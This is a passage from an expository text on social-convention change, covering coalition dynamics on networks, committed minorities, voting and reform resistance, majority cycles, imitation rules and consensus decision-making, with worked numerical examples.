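When people maximise closely enough, the wait for a better convention is shorter if that convention is much better than the current one, because fewer people then need to depart from the current one. The wait is longer if people are more rational in the model's sense, if they lose more by departing, or if the classes are larger. Trade raises the payoff from any working match, including the inferior one, so opening an economy to trade makes people lose more by departing and can delay the move to a better convention.

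Belloc and Bowles then relax the assumption that everyone acts alone. In what they call a collectivist society, people sometimes depart from the norm in groups, so that if one brother does, his siblings do too. This reduces the number of independent actors. Suppose there are 20 workers, the good match pays each side 2, the bad one pays 1 and a mismatch pays nothing. Employers change their contracts once more than a third of workers have changed their norm. That takes seven workers if each acts alone, or two of the five firms if workers always change together in firms of four.

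| Chance of a departure (σ) | Wait when workers act alone | Wait when firms of four act together |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (β = 2) | 196 periods | 10 periods |
| 1.8% (β = 4) | 27 million periods | 330 periods |

The improvement is enormous, but it depends on assuming that a firm of four departs from the old ways as readily as one person does. In this calculation, groups also always help, because they only depart from the old ways, whereas real groups can just as well agree to return to them.

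### Small coalitions that choose for themselves

Newton and Angus let groups do both. In a different example that illustrates their setting, households trade grain with their neighbours and use either an old measure or a new one that wastes less. A household earns 1 from each neighbour if both use the old measure, α if both use the new one, and nothing if their measures differ. The efficiency advantage of the new measure is α, which is greater than 1. A household does better with the new measure if more than 1/(1 + α) of its neighbours use it. If α is only slightly above 1, this threshold is just under half. Every household would prefer that all households used the new measure, which is both efficient and risk-dominant.

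In each period, a coalition of at most k households is drawn at random (k is a size limit here, not a quota). Any two members must be linked by a chain of neighbours within the coalition. The members may jointly change measures in any way that leaves none of them worse off. Each member then independently makes an error with probability ε, picking a measure at random. With k = 1, each household acts alone.

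Each coalition therefore decides by unanimity among its own members and has no duty to consider anyone else. This is an intermediate case between having no decision procedure and having a common one.

Newton and Angus work through a large grid on which every household has four neighbours. They count how many errors the population needs before the new measure can take hold, starting from a state in which everybody uses the old one:

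| Efficiency advantage | Errors needed when households act alone | Errors needed with coalitions of up to four |
|---|---|---|
| α below 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| α from 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| α from 2 to 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each extra error multiplies the wait by roughly 1/ε, or a hundred if households err 1% of the time. When the new measure is at least twice as good, coalitions adopt it without any errors, which Newton and Angus call a reforming effect. But when it is less than one and a half times as good, the freedom to act together makes the wait longer, even though nobody in this population has an interest in keeping the old measure. They call this a conservative effect.

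### Why a coalition gives up a good practice

The smallest patch that can survive when households act alone is a square of four. Each household has two neighbours inside the square and two outside it. Suppose α = 1.2. A household in the square earns 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 from the two adopters next to it. If it alone went back to the old measure, it would trade with its two outside neighbours and earn 2, so it keeps the new measure.

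Suppose two adjacent adopters can talk to each other. If both go back, each trades with its two outside neighbours and with the other, and earns 3. Neither loses, so they may well agree to do it. The two remaining adopters then have only each other as fellow adopters and earn 1.2 each. Each could earn 3 by going back, so they do too, and the patch disappears.

Each of the four then earns 4, with four neighbours on the old measure, instead of the 2.4 they earned in the patch. A meeting of all four adopters would have reached the same decision. It may be a mistake only when the whole population is considered, because each of them would earn 4.8 if everyone used the new measure, and their patch was a first step towards that. A meeting of the whole population could choose 4.8 over 4 directly.

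The thresholds follow from the same sums. Two households that have just left the square, or two just outside it that might join, compare 3 outside with 2α inside. Pairs therefore leave when α is below 1.5 and join when it is above 1.5. Four households starting a new square compare the 4 they have with the 2α they would get, so they need α to be at least 2.

A three-by-three patch of adopters can withstand coalitions however small the advantage. The household in the middle has only adopters around it and already earns the most it can, so it will not join any plan to switch back. The four households beside it will not switch back without it, and the corners will not switch back without those four. Newton and Angus call such a patch parochial. It has a core with no neighbours outside the patch, and every other member has at least as many neighbours deeper inside the patch as outside it. When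 the advantage is small, starting such a patch takes three errors along a diagonal, which accounts for the third error in the table.

The conservative effect arises because the old measure is worth more when others share it. In the pasture game, open grazing yields 4 beside a neighbour who rotates and 3 beside one who grazes openly, so returning to it is less attractive when a neighbour does the same. A household willing to abandon rotation with a partner would be even more willing to do so alone, so coalitions cannot break up a patch of rotating households that individuals would keep. Newton and Angus use this argument for a related game in which the old practice yields the same payoff whatever others do. The conservative effect is therefore more of a danger for shared measures, languages or market days, where people want to match each other, than for rules that tempt people to free-ride.

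In that related game, coalitions can leave a population permanently split between practices. Newton and Angus model tight cliques with few links between them, where coalitions of up to eight can change practice together. The efficient practice is risky but yields a third more than the safe one. In the long run, cliques of nine or ten adopt the efficient practice, cliques of 18 or more keep the safe one, and a clique of three follows its outside neighbours. Newton and Angus suggest that organisations might want teams small enough to change together, but not so small that outsiders determine what they do.

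### Which networks help or hinder coalitions

Belloc and Bowles expect joint action to speed change, and in some networks it does. Newton and Angus (2015) confirm this for populations in which everyone interacts with everyone, such as our village of twenty. In such a village, either enough households have adopted the new practice for all to follow, or everyone goes back, so there are no small patches for coalitions to dismantle. The same is true around the lake.

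In any network, coalitions help if the new practice is good enough. Newton and Angus prove that an α above the largest number of neighbours anyone has is always sufficient. Coalitions also help if they are large enough, since a coalition of the whole population can agree to switch. Between these cases, increasing the size of coalitions can first lengthen the wait and then shorten it.

A small change to the network can reverse the effect. Newton and Angus attach one clique of ten households to a grid and give the new measure only a tiny advantage. When households act alone, it takes four errors to bring the new measure into the clique, and this is the hardest step of the whole change. Coalitions of up to nine need only one error, because the other nine households then gain by switching together. The new measure spreads outward from the clique, and the hardest step now takes two errors instead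 of four.

The results also suggest that trust can make communities less adaptable. Habits of trust and cooperation let small groups coordinate, and Newton and Angus point out that this ability can keep a society poor by helping innovators return to established practices.

### Simulations on real networks

The theory describes what happens as errors become vanishingly rare. To test whether the effects hold at ordinary error rates, Newton and Angus simulated choices on five networks that researchers had recorded among real people. Each run started with everybody using the old practice. According to an earlier draft of their paper, the program formed each coalition by drawing a size at random up to the limit, then building the group outward from a random person through that person's contacts.

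The table shows the average number of periods until the new practice spread, for people acting alone and for coalitions of up to four. "Over" means that some or all runs had not finished when the simulation stopped.

| Network | α = 1.1, alone | α = 1.1, coalitions | α = 2, alone | α = 2, coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club, 34 members | 56,000 | over 182,000 | 4,700 | 470 |
| Papuan village exchanging taro, 22 households | over 182,000 | 30,000 | 930 | 160 |
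| Scientific co-authors, 379 people | 42,000 | 38,000 | 8,000 | 1,900 |
| Zambian tailor shop, 39 workers | over 87,000 | over 200,000 | 980 | 1,800 |
| Part of Facebook, 95 people | 445,000 | over 1,490,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 |

In the first two rows, people erred 1% of the time and a run ended when 95% had adopted the new practice. Runs on the other three networks were too slow under these settings, so Newton and Angus raised the error rate to 10% and ended runs at 80% adoption. Results are therefore comparable only within a row.

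At α = 1.1, coalitions delayed change in the karate club, the tailor shop and the Facebook network, made little difference among the co-authors, and sped up change in the Papuan village. At α = 2, they sped up change in every network except the tailor shop, where workers averaged about eight contacts, the most of the five networks. In the tailor shop, coalitions helped only at α = 3, when change took 230 periods with them and 590 without.

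Some of these differences come from the way the program counts time, since a larger coalition can make several switches in one period. Newton and Angus treat only differences of about a factor of ten as evidence for the theory. The tenfold gain in the karate club at α = 2 meets that standard, but the gain among the co-authors is too small. The clearest delay is in the tailor shop at α = 1.6, where coalitions took 29,000 periods and individuals took 2,600.

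The delay arises while adopters are few. On the grid with α = 1.1, most runs in which people acted alone finished within the limit of 200,000 periods, but runs with coalitions of up to eight did not. When Newton and Angus started the same grid with half the population already using the new practice, coalitions took about 1,000 periods and individuals about 2,200.

### Committed minorities

The people considered so far depart from a convention by accident and return to it as soon as that benefits them. A campaigner for a new rule may follow it for years, however much worse off it leaves them. Researchers who study tipping points try to determine how many such campaigners are needed before everyone else follows.

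In De, Nau and colleagues (2018), in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures*, the answer depends on how much people care about conforming. People weigh the payoff of a norm against whether most others follow it, with weight m on conformity. In the version of the model where only the majority norm earns any credit for conformity, a better norm can grow from a minority only if

m < d / (1 + d)

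where d is its payoff advantage. With d = 0.7, the limit is 0.41. A culture just inside the limit, at m = 0.4, changes 18 times more slowly than one at m = 0.2 while the new norm is in the minority. Once the new norm has a majority, the more conformist culture changes slightly faster, because the pressure that held people back now pushes them on. An observer who saw no movement for a long time could easily conclude that such a culture would never change.

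Laboratory experiments support the idea that conventions have tipping points. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had people interact until they shared a convention, then studied minorities that pushed for another one. They found that a minority had to reach a critical size to start the change. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, put the usual estimate of this size from experiments and models at 20–30% of the population. They also cite controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues (2021), who showed that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point.

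A rough calculation suggests how a committed minority of a quarter can be enough to change a convention, even though switching between two equally good conventions pays only when half of the others have switched. Suppose everyone outside the minority follows whatever the majority did in their last few encounters. With a short memory, some people will by chance have met mostly members of the minority, and they will switch. This makes the new convention more common, which leads others to switch. If people remember five encounters, a committed share of about 17% sets off a complete change. If they remember eleven, it takes about 24%, and if they know what everyone in the population does, it takes half.

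By the same calculation, a committed minority would not be enough to bring rotation to the pasture, because a household benefits from rotating only if more than three quarters of the others do. A household that remembers eleven encounters would rotate only if at least nine of them were with rotating households. The committed share must then be about 57%, whereas a majority vote in the village of twenty would need only 55%.

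Penalties raise this threshold further. If the village also fined a household 3 for each dealing in which it rotated and its neighbour did not, a household would do better by rotating only if more than six sevenths of the others rotated. In the experiment that Molho and colleagues summarise, the participants who chose high penalties created the same kind of obstacle for themselves.

Shymanski and colleagues simulate people on a network who copy the local majority, along with a committed minority that moves around by swapping places with neighbours. In many of their settings the minority always wins eventually, so they try to predict how long tipping takes. Mobility speeds up the change most, while memory and the number of contacts have smaller effects. A campaigner who visits many households can therefore achieve more than one who stays at home, even without persuading anyone by argument.

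The model leaves out payoffs and penalties, and it assumes that campaigners never give up. A herder who rotates alone earns nothing from it each season, and few could keep that up for as long as the slower simulations require.

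## Voting: majorities, supermajorities and vetoes

A household that starts rotating alone earns nothing from it, but one that votes for rotation and loses still earns 3, like everyone else. Early supporters of rotation therefore lose nothing by voting for it, as long as members comply with the result.

In the pasture game, voters who understood that every household gains from rotation would pass it under any quota, even unanimity. Yet groups do reject better rules and adopt worse ones. Members may not know whether they personally will gain, may misjudge what a rule will do, or may want different things. Changing the quota helps with some of these problems and makes others worse.

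### Not knowing who will gain

Suppose 101 herders vote on whether to open their market to outside buyers, who want cattle. Forty keep cattle and would gain 3 each. The other 61 keep goats. If the market opens, 20 of the goat-keepers will switch to cattle and gain 3 each, while 41 will fail to switch and lose 2 each. Everybody knows these numbers, but no goat-keeper knows who will succeed.

A goat-keeper's expected result is (20 × 3 − 41 × 2) / 61, a loss of about 0.36, so all 61 vote against the reform and it fails by 61 to 40. Yet 60 of the 101 herders would have gained, and the net gain across all herders would have been 98. If the goat-keepers had known their own futures, the reform would have passed by 60 to 41.

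Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, use this argument to explain why governments often fail to adopt efficient policies. Their voters are rational and risk-neutral. In the full model, workers must pay a cost to find out how well they would do in another industry, so they cannot know this when they vote.

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In another of their examples, 10% of voters know that they will gain 0.3 each. The other 90% again do not know whether they are among the 20% of all voters who will gain 0.3 each or the 70% who will lose 0.067 each. On average they expect to gain 0.015, so everybody votes in favour. Afterwards, the 70% discover that they have lost and can vote to repeal the reform, even though total gains are still about twice total losses.

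Over repeated votes, however, uncertainty favours the old rule, because voters find out how they fare under a reform only if they adopt it. They can reverse a reform they regret, but after rejecting one they have learned nothing that would change their next vote. Fernandez and Rodrik add that the prospect of repeal can defeat a reform. Workers who would pay to move permanently to another industry may not think it worthwhile for a few years, so they may vote against a reform they would have supported if they had expected it to last.

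As evidence, Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became their firmest defender. This pattern fits the theory, but *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment using the same trade model, offers another explanation, in which a reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it. Those people then vote to keep the reform, even if they would have rejected it had they known their own gains and losses in advance. Later popularity is therefore weak evidence that a majority stood to gain all along. This explanation also suggests that voters repeal adopted reforms less often than the original argument implies.

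The cattle-keepers could try to win the vote by promising to compensate anyone who loses. To cover 41 losses of 2, each of the 60 winners would pay about 1.37 and still be 1.63 better off. But once the market is open, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop the payments. A goat-keeper who foresees this has no reason to believe the promise. Fernandez and Rodrik raise this problem themselves.

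### When other people's support looks suspicious

Matters can get worse if a few members know more than the rest. Suppose a plan for a new well would make three of five herders better off by 2 each and the other two worse off by 2 each. A herder who doesn't know which group she is in has a three-in-five chance of gaining and expects to gain 0.4 on average. Her vote changes the result only if exactly two of the others vote in favour, so she should consider what she could infer from that split.

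If the only people who vote in favour are those who have learned that they will gain, then two of the three winning places are already taken. One place is left for the three remaining herders, so her chance of gaining is only about one in three, and she now expects to lose about 0.67. She votes against, and so does every other uninformed herder. The well fails unless all three winners happen to know in advance that they will gain. (The calculation assumes that few herders have such knowledge.)

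*Adverse Selection in Distributive Politics* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2020) analyses this kind of suspicion, in which an uninformed voter takes other people's support for a policy as a sign that she is unlikely to benefit from it. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows that this suspicion can lead a majority to support policies that go against both its preferences and its information. It arises only if voters have different information and care about who gets the benefits. In the pasture game, all households gain equally, so a neighbour's support for rotation would be good news.

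Voters don't see how a rejected plan would have worked, so experience can't cure such suspicion. According to *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), Ali, Mihm, Siga and Tergiman (2021) found in both theory and experiment that zero-sum thinking persists when people do not learn what would have happened otherwise.

### Trying a rule while sharing control over it

The 61 goat-keepers would also reject a trial season to resolve the uncertainty if a majority could then make the open market permanent. They can predict that 60 herders will vote to keep it, and that each goat-keeper has a two-in-three chance of being among the 41 who lose.

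In *Learning While Voting*, Strulovici (2010) studies groups that vote repeatedly on whether to keep a new rule, when members can learn whether it suits them only by living under it. Each member faces two risks that someone deciding alone would not. The rule may turn out badly for her while a majority does well and keeps it, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Or she may do well under the rule but see the others abandon it, which is winner frustration.

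In the simplest case, a trial immediately shows everyone whether the new rule suits them. Suppose five herders each earn 10 under the old rule. The new rule suits each of them with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and pays nothing to those it does not suit. A trial costs nothing, and afterwards each herder votes for whichever rule pays them more. The table shows the average herder's expected gain from agreeing to the trial, for two possible payoffs to those whom the new rule suits.

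| Votes needed to keep the new rule | Expected gain if it pays 15 | Expected gain if it pays 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.22 | 2.78 |
| 2 | −1.41 | 3.81 |
| 3 (majority) | −0.03 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.05 | 0.20 |

When the new rule pays 15, the herders would turn down even a free trial under majority rule. If exactly three did well, the group would keep the new rule, which would pay 45 in total instead of 50. With a quota of four, they would accept the trial. A herder deciding alone would always accept it and expect to gain 2. When the new rule pays 30, the best quota is two, since two winners already earn 60. Strulovici proves in general that no fixed quota is best in all circumstances.

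### Why majorities give up too soon

Learning usually takes time. In Strulovici's main model, the old rule pays everyone a steady income s. The new rule pays nothing to people it does not suit and occasional lump sums, worth g per unit of time on average, to those it does. The first lump sum tells its recipient that the rule suits them. Everyone else becomes more doubtful the longer they wait. A person deciding alone gives up when the probability that the rule suits them falls to

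μs / (μg + g − s)

where μ measures how impatient the person is relative to how fast the lump sums arrive. In one of Strulovici's numerical examples, g is ten times s and μ is 0.1, so this person gives up at a probability of 1%. Someone who saw no value in learning would give up at s/g, which is 10%, because below that point the new rule pays less on average than the old one.

Voters in a group give up somewhere between these two points. When the known winners are one short of a majority, Strulovici's equations imply that the members who are still unsure want to give up at 1.1% in a group of three, 2.5% in a group of 17 and 8.2% in a group of 101. In a very large group they behave as if learning had no value, because each member has little influence over what the group does with the knowledge.

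Another reason unsure members stop too early under majority rule is that they ignore the income of those who already know they have gained. In a village of twenty households where each earns 1 under the old rule and winners earn 3 under the new one, seven known winners together earn 21, more than the 20 the whole village earned under the old rule. Keeping the new rule is then efficient even if nobody else ever benefits, but the other thirteen households can vote it out.

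Each new winner makes unsure members more willing to continue with the new rule, even though it brings the winners closer to taking control. Unsure members put up with the rule in the hope of becoming winners themselves, and that is worth little if the group is likely to abandon the rule soon afterwards. Their prospects worsen only when the winners reach a majority and the others can no longer end it.

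If the new rule needs unanimous support, the loser trap disappears because any loser can end the trial. But a winner can then keep the new rule only if everyone else also turns out to be a winner. In a group of three with one known winner and a very large possible gain, the unsure members give up on the new rule sooner under unanimity than under majority rule.

Strulovici shows that a quota that rises on a schedule can produce the efficient result. Few members can have succeeded early on, so a low quota gives the rule time to work. Later, a good rule should have produced more winners, so the group can reasonably require more votes. In the village of twenty, the quota would end at seven, well short of a majority.

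The members have to commit to this schedule at the outset, when they all have the same prospects and would all choose it. If they set each quota as they go, the outcome can be inefficient, because unsure members who hold power at a later vote will choose what suits them and disregard the winners. Merely promising to keep a rule for five years can make the outcome worse, because members then can't react to what they learn.

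All of this assumes that people learn about a new rule from its successes. If the rule instead works unnoticed for most people and occasionally ruins someone, a trial can also last too long, because the unsure majority ignores the losses of those already ruined, just as it ignored the winners' gains in the earlier case.

*Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study based on a simpler model, found that groups did better under simple majority than under the voting rule that is optimal in theory, in which members do not vote during the intermediate stages of a trial. People may also stop early for reasons unrelated to voting. In the dissertation *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, participants who experimented alone commonly gave up sooner than the theory predicts, apparently in part because they disliked risk. A group that abandons a promising rule may therefore be doing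 what its members would have done individually.

### Vetoes and side payments

If winners can share their gains, members have less to fear from trying a reform. *Policy Experimentation in Committees* (Anesi and Bowen, 2021) studies a committee that chooses between a risky reform and a safe alternative in every period. Without redistribution, the outcome is almost always inefficient. If members can redistribute even a small amount, an efficient outcome is possible under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. With veto players, it is possible only if members can redistribute enough. Anesi and Bowen conclude that veto rights are a greater obstacle to experimenting well than limits on redistribution.

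A veto requires larger payments to those who lose from a new rule. Suppose a rule pays 15 to four of the five herders and nothing to the fifth, raising the total from 50 to 60. If the fifth herder has a veto, the others must pay her at least 10 to make up for her lost income. That is 2.5 each, which leaves each of them with 12.5. But if custom allows the village to collect no more than 1 from each of them, she receives at most 4 and blocks the rule. Without a veto, the four could outvote her without paying her.

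Anesi and Bowen show that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that a committee will reach it. The payments also have to be credible, which was the problem with the cattle-keepers' promise.

### Overlooking how other people will respond

Voters can know exactly what they would earn under a rule in every situation and still misjudge the rule, because they do not foresee how it will change other people's behaviour. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) tested this in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* by letting participants choose between two games. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The other was the same game with a small tax on cooperating and a larger tax on defecting.

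The payoffs below are an illustration with the same structure as the experiment. The tax is 1 for cooperating and 4 for defecting.

| What happens | Player's payoff without the tax | Player's payoff with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8 | 7 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 2 | 1 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 10 | 6 |
| Both defect | 4 | 0 |

The tax lowers every payoff in the table, but it makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does (7 rather than 6 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other doesn't). Players who follow their own interest therefore earn 4 each without the tax and 7 each with it.

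A majority of participants nevertheless preferred the game without the tax, as Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) recount in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*. They noticed what the tax would cost them but underestimated how much it would increase others' cooperation. In the illustration, a player who would defect without the tax and cooperate with it should support the tax only if she expects it to raise the other player's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. The true increase is 100 points, from never to always. A player who expects an increase of 40 points is right that the tax makes cooperation more likely, but still votes for the worse game.

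Such voters differ from those in the simulation by Currie and colleagues, where free-riders voted for a fine because they correctly foresaw its long-run benefits. Ghidoni and colleagues also describe a study by Nunnari and colleagues (2024), which found that people are more likely to support efficient reforms if they have greater cognitive ability or believe that other citizens can understand the reform and adjust to it. A voter who understands a reform may therefore still oppose it because she doubts that other citizens understand it.

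Ghidoni and colleagues looked for a reform that would appeal even to pessimists. In their "priority" policy, a player who cooperates while the other defects receives a prize, and a player who defects while the other cooperates pays a penalty. If both are 3 in the example and there is no tax, a lone cooperator earns 5 and a lone defector earns 7. Mutual cooperation still earns each player 8, and mutual defection 4. Cooperating is again the better choice whatever the other player does. A pessimist who expects the other player to defect under either policy now gains from the reform, because she would earn 5 instead of 4. If the policy works, both players cooperate and nobody receives the prize or pays the penalty.

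They tested this with 1,104 participants, who played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma before voting on whether to keep it or replace it with a better game. Different participants voted on different replacements. The descriptions were neutral and never mentioned taxes, prizes or punishments. The last column of the table gives the probability, calculated from the response curve, that a random group of five such voters would adopt the better game by majority vote.

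| Proposed replacement | Share in favour | Chance that a group of five adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 27.5% | 13% |
| Tax and priority | 41.7% | 35% |
| Priority alone | 70% | 84% |

Majority rule magnifies differences in support, so redesigning the proposal has a large effect on how often groups improve. Changing the quota would help less. With the proposed tax, a quota of two votes out of five would let more groups escape the dilemma, but it would also let two confused voters pass a harmful rule.

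Some participants who preferred the prisoner's dilemma expected more cooperation in it than occurred. The priority policy does not fully solve this problem. In the illustration, someone who thinks half of the others will cooperate under either policy would expect to earn 7 on average by defecting in the old game and 6.5 by cooperating under the new one, and so would prefer to keep the old game.

Participants voted again after five rounds under the policy that had won the first vote. Support for the prisoner's dilemma fell when the alternative involved a tax, but not when the alternative was priority alone, which already had high support. Experience can therefore partly correct misjudgments about a policy's effects, but a group that votes down the better game never gets to experience it. Ghidoni and colleagues found little sign that attachment to the existing policy was the main cause of opposition.

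### Three or more rules

A majority vote between two rules always produces a winner if the number of voters is odd, but a vote among three rules may not. Suppose a village has three equally large groups, one keeping cattle, one sheep and one goats, and is choosing among open grazing, rotation and fenced private plots. The table gives each household's payoff.

| | Open grazing | Rotation | Private plots |
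|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle-keepers | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Sheep-keepers | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Goat-keepers | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The cattle-keepers and sheep-keepers vote to replace open grazing with private plots. The cattle-keepers and goat-keepers vote to replace private plots with rotation, and the sheep-keepers and goat-keepers vote to replace rotation with open grazing. Because of this majority cycle, if the village votes every year on whichever proposal can defeat the current rule, it never settles on one, even though a two-thirds majority approves every change.

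Rotation has the highest total payoff (15 for one household of each kind, against 12 for either alternative), but the village uses it only one year in three. A quota above two-thirds would stop the cycle by locking in whichever rule the village already had, whether that was rotation or an inefficient rule such as open grazing.

A rule that beats every alternative in pairwise votes is called a Condorcet winner. When one exists, majority voting can settle on it, but it need not be efficient. Suppose five herders vote on a rule under which three of them gain 1 each and two lose 10 each. The rule passes and makes the group worse off by 17. Requiring four votes would block it, but would also block a rule under which three herders gain 10 each and two lose 1 each, which would make the group better off by 28. Any quota either passes both proposals or rejects both, because each has three supporters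 and two opponents. Only unanimity guarantees that members who know their own interests never adopt a rule that lowers the group's total payoff, and in this example it would reject both proposals.

A vote doesn't show how much the voter cares. Fernandez and Rodrik likewise note that their own argument fails if some mechanism translates the strength of people's preferences into outcomes at no cost. Payments can partly do this. The two herders who stand to lose 10 could offer each of the other three 2 to vote against the rule. That would cost them 3 each, and all five would be better off than if the rule passed. But the three could propose the rule again next year and ask for another payment.

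### Imitation that follows the arithmetic of voting

Majority cycles and inefficient majority winners can also arise where nobody votes. Urbano Arellano and Wang (2026), in *Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation*, describe a large population in which each person follows one personal rule, such as always being optimistic, in every situation. In each period, everyone faces a situation, or context, drawn at random. Each person compares their result with that of one other person in the same context and may adopt that person's rule if it did better. Anyone who switches then uses the new rule in all contexts, including those where it does badly.

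In the simplest version, people always copy someone who did better. For any two rules i and j, let W(i, j) be the share of contexts in which i does better minus the share in which j does better, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. If μ(i) is the current share of people who follow rule i, the share in the next period is

μ(i) × [1 + Σ W(i, j) μ(j)], summed over all rules j

W(i, j) has the form of a margin of victory in a weighted vote. Each context counts toward the rule that performs better in it, and common contexts count more than rare ones. The process therefore aggregates the rules' performance across contexts rather than people's preferences about rules, and there is no group decision and no common rule in force.

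Urbano Arellano and Wang prove that a population reaches consensus on a rule from every starting point at which all rules have some followers if and only if that rule is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other rule in pairwise comparison. Such a rule can therefore take over even if it starts with very few followers. Conventions generally cannot, because their payoff depends on how many others follow them, whereas the payoff from a rule here does not.

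As with voting, the winner may be inefficient. Suppose herders on separate pastures keep either large or small herds, and each season each herder has a 60% chance of good ground and a 40% chance of poor ground. A large herd earns 1 more than a small one on good ground and 10 less on poor ground. Large herds earn 3.4 less on average, but they win the comparison in 60% of cases, so W is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in their favour. Large herds therefore take over, and by the formula for the speed of convergence, the share of small herds eventually shrinks by a fifth each season.

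Imitation can avoid this mistake if people respond to the size of a difference. When the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in payoff, the rule with the highest average payoff wins, and the herders end up with small herds. The copying formula that Wang, Su and Plotkin use lies between the two cases. With these payoffs, small herds win if the strength of learning, s, is below about 1.6, and large herds win if it is higher. When s is high, people copy an advantage of 1 almost as readily as an advantage of 10, so copying, like a show of hands, barely reflects the size of the advantage.

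Proportional copying is also essentially the only kind of copying that always lets the population settle down. If people simply copy whoever did better, the population can cycle. Urbano Arellano and Wang give an example in which three contexts rank three rules in the same circular pattern as the cattle-, sheep- and goat-keepers. If one context occurs more than half the time, its best rule takes over, but if every context occurs less than half the time, the population fails to settle from almost any starting point. Almost everyone adopts each rule in turn, and then it nearly disappears. In a village of twenty households, such a rule could easily lose its last follower by chance, and whichever of the two remaining rules does better in more contexts would then take over.

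## Deciding by consensus: the cost of time

Many groups settle their rules without counting votes. Powers, Perret and Currie (2023), in *Playing the political game*, give the example of the Enga of Papua New Guinea, whose clans of a few hundred people meet to decide how to deal with other groups, and all the men have to agree. In a vote that requires unanimity, one objection leaves the old rule in force, whereas in a consensus meeting people who disagree keep talking and shift their positions until they are close enough to act. This takes time they could have spent hunting, fishing or farming.

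### How a meeting converges

Suppose a village has accepted rotation in principle but not agreed how much of the pasture to close. Each member has a figure in mind between 0 (none of it) and 1 (all of it). In *An investigation of the role of leadership in consensus decision-making*, Perret and Powers (2022) simulate this kind of discussion as follows.

1. Each member starts with a position drawn at random between 0 and 1.
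2. One member speaks. The chance that it is member i is θi⁴ / Σθ⁴, where θ is talkativeness.
3. Another member, chosen at random, listens and moves from position x to x + r(β/γ)(y − x). Here y is the speaker's position, β is the speaker's persuasiveness, γ is the listener's stubbornness, and r is 0.1.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the standard deviation of the positions, a measure of their spread, is below 0.05. The group then adopts the average position.

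An ordinary member scores 1 on all three traits. If an ordinary member at 0.2 listens to another at 0.8, the listener closes a tenth of the gap and moves to 0.26. A speaker with a persuasiveness of 5 would move the same listener to 0.5. If the listener instead had a stubbornness of 5, an ordinary speaker would move them only to 0.212.

A group of N equal members needs about 2N/r discussions to reach consensus. With r = 0.1, a group of 100 needs about 2,000 discussions, so each member has to listen about twenty times.

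If one of the 100 members scores 10 on every trait, this leader does 99% of the talking and completely wins over each ordinary listener in one conversation. By a rough calculation from the same rules, the group agrees after about 400 discussions, because many are with people who have already heard the leader while a few others have not.

A second leader removes much of this advantage. For L very talkative leaders, Perret and Powers approximate the number of discussions as (2N/r)(1 − 1/L), which gives 1,000 for two leaders and 1,600 for five. The formula gives zero for one leader because it omits the time the leader needs to reach everybody. Followers go back and forth between the leaders, who seldom listen to each other and give way by only a tenth when they do. If the leaders start far apart, the group takes longer on average than it would with no leaders.

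Perret and Powers also varied the three traits separately and found that talkativeness mattered most. A persuasive leader who spoke no more often than anyone else saved the group no time, and the leader's stubbornness made little difference. The drawback of saving time this way is that the group ends up close to the leader's initial position.

### Waiting for the most stubborn member

Perret and Powers adapted their procedure from *Convergence to consensus in heterogeneous groups and the emergence of informal leadership* (Gavrilets, Auerbach and van Vugt, 2016), a study of how differences between members affect the time to agreement. In the 2016 model, members have an agreeability between 0 and 1 instead of a stubbornness, and a listener closes a share of the gap equal to the listener's agreeability times the speaker's persuasiveness.

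The time to consensus is then roughly proportional to

1 / (average persuasiveness × harmonic mean of agreeability)

The harmonic mean is the number of members divided by the sum of 1/agreeability, so one very low value lowers it a lot. In a group of ten who all have an agreeability of 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.5. If one of them has an agreeability of 0.05 instead, the ordinary average falls only to 0.455, but the harmonic mean falls to 0.26 and agreement takes nearly twice as long. With two such members, it takes almost three times as long.

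Differences in persuasiveness have much less effect. The group can largely ignore an unconvincing member's view and converge on what the others think, but it has to wait for a member who hardly changes their mind, or else adopt that member's position. Stubbornness therefore also gives a member influence. In this model, a member who is twice as persuasive as another, half as agreeable and twice as likely to be listened to has eight times as much influence on the result.

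If all members are equally agreeable, even a very large group takes less than twice as long to reach consensus as a small one. The time grows roughly in proportion to group size only when agreeability varies widely, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very stubborn.

### Why larger groups take longer

Archaeologists call the growing difficulty of organising larger groups scalar stress. Whether it appears in these models depends on how many conversations can take place at once. Gavrilets and colleagues measure time by how often each member listens, so a group of 1,000 holds a hundred times as many conversations in the same period as a group of ten. In a doctoral thesis, Perret says this is why they found only a weak effect of group size, and argues that a crowd is unlikely to sort itself into separate conversations without rules. If each member has to listen twenty times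 and only one pair can talk at a time, ten people need 200 conversations and 1,000 people need 20,000.

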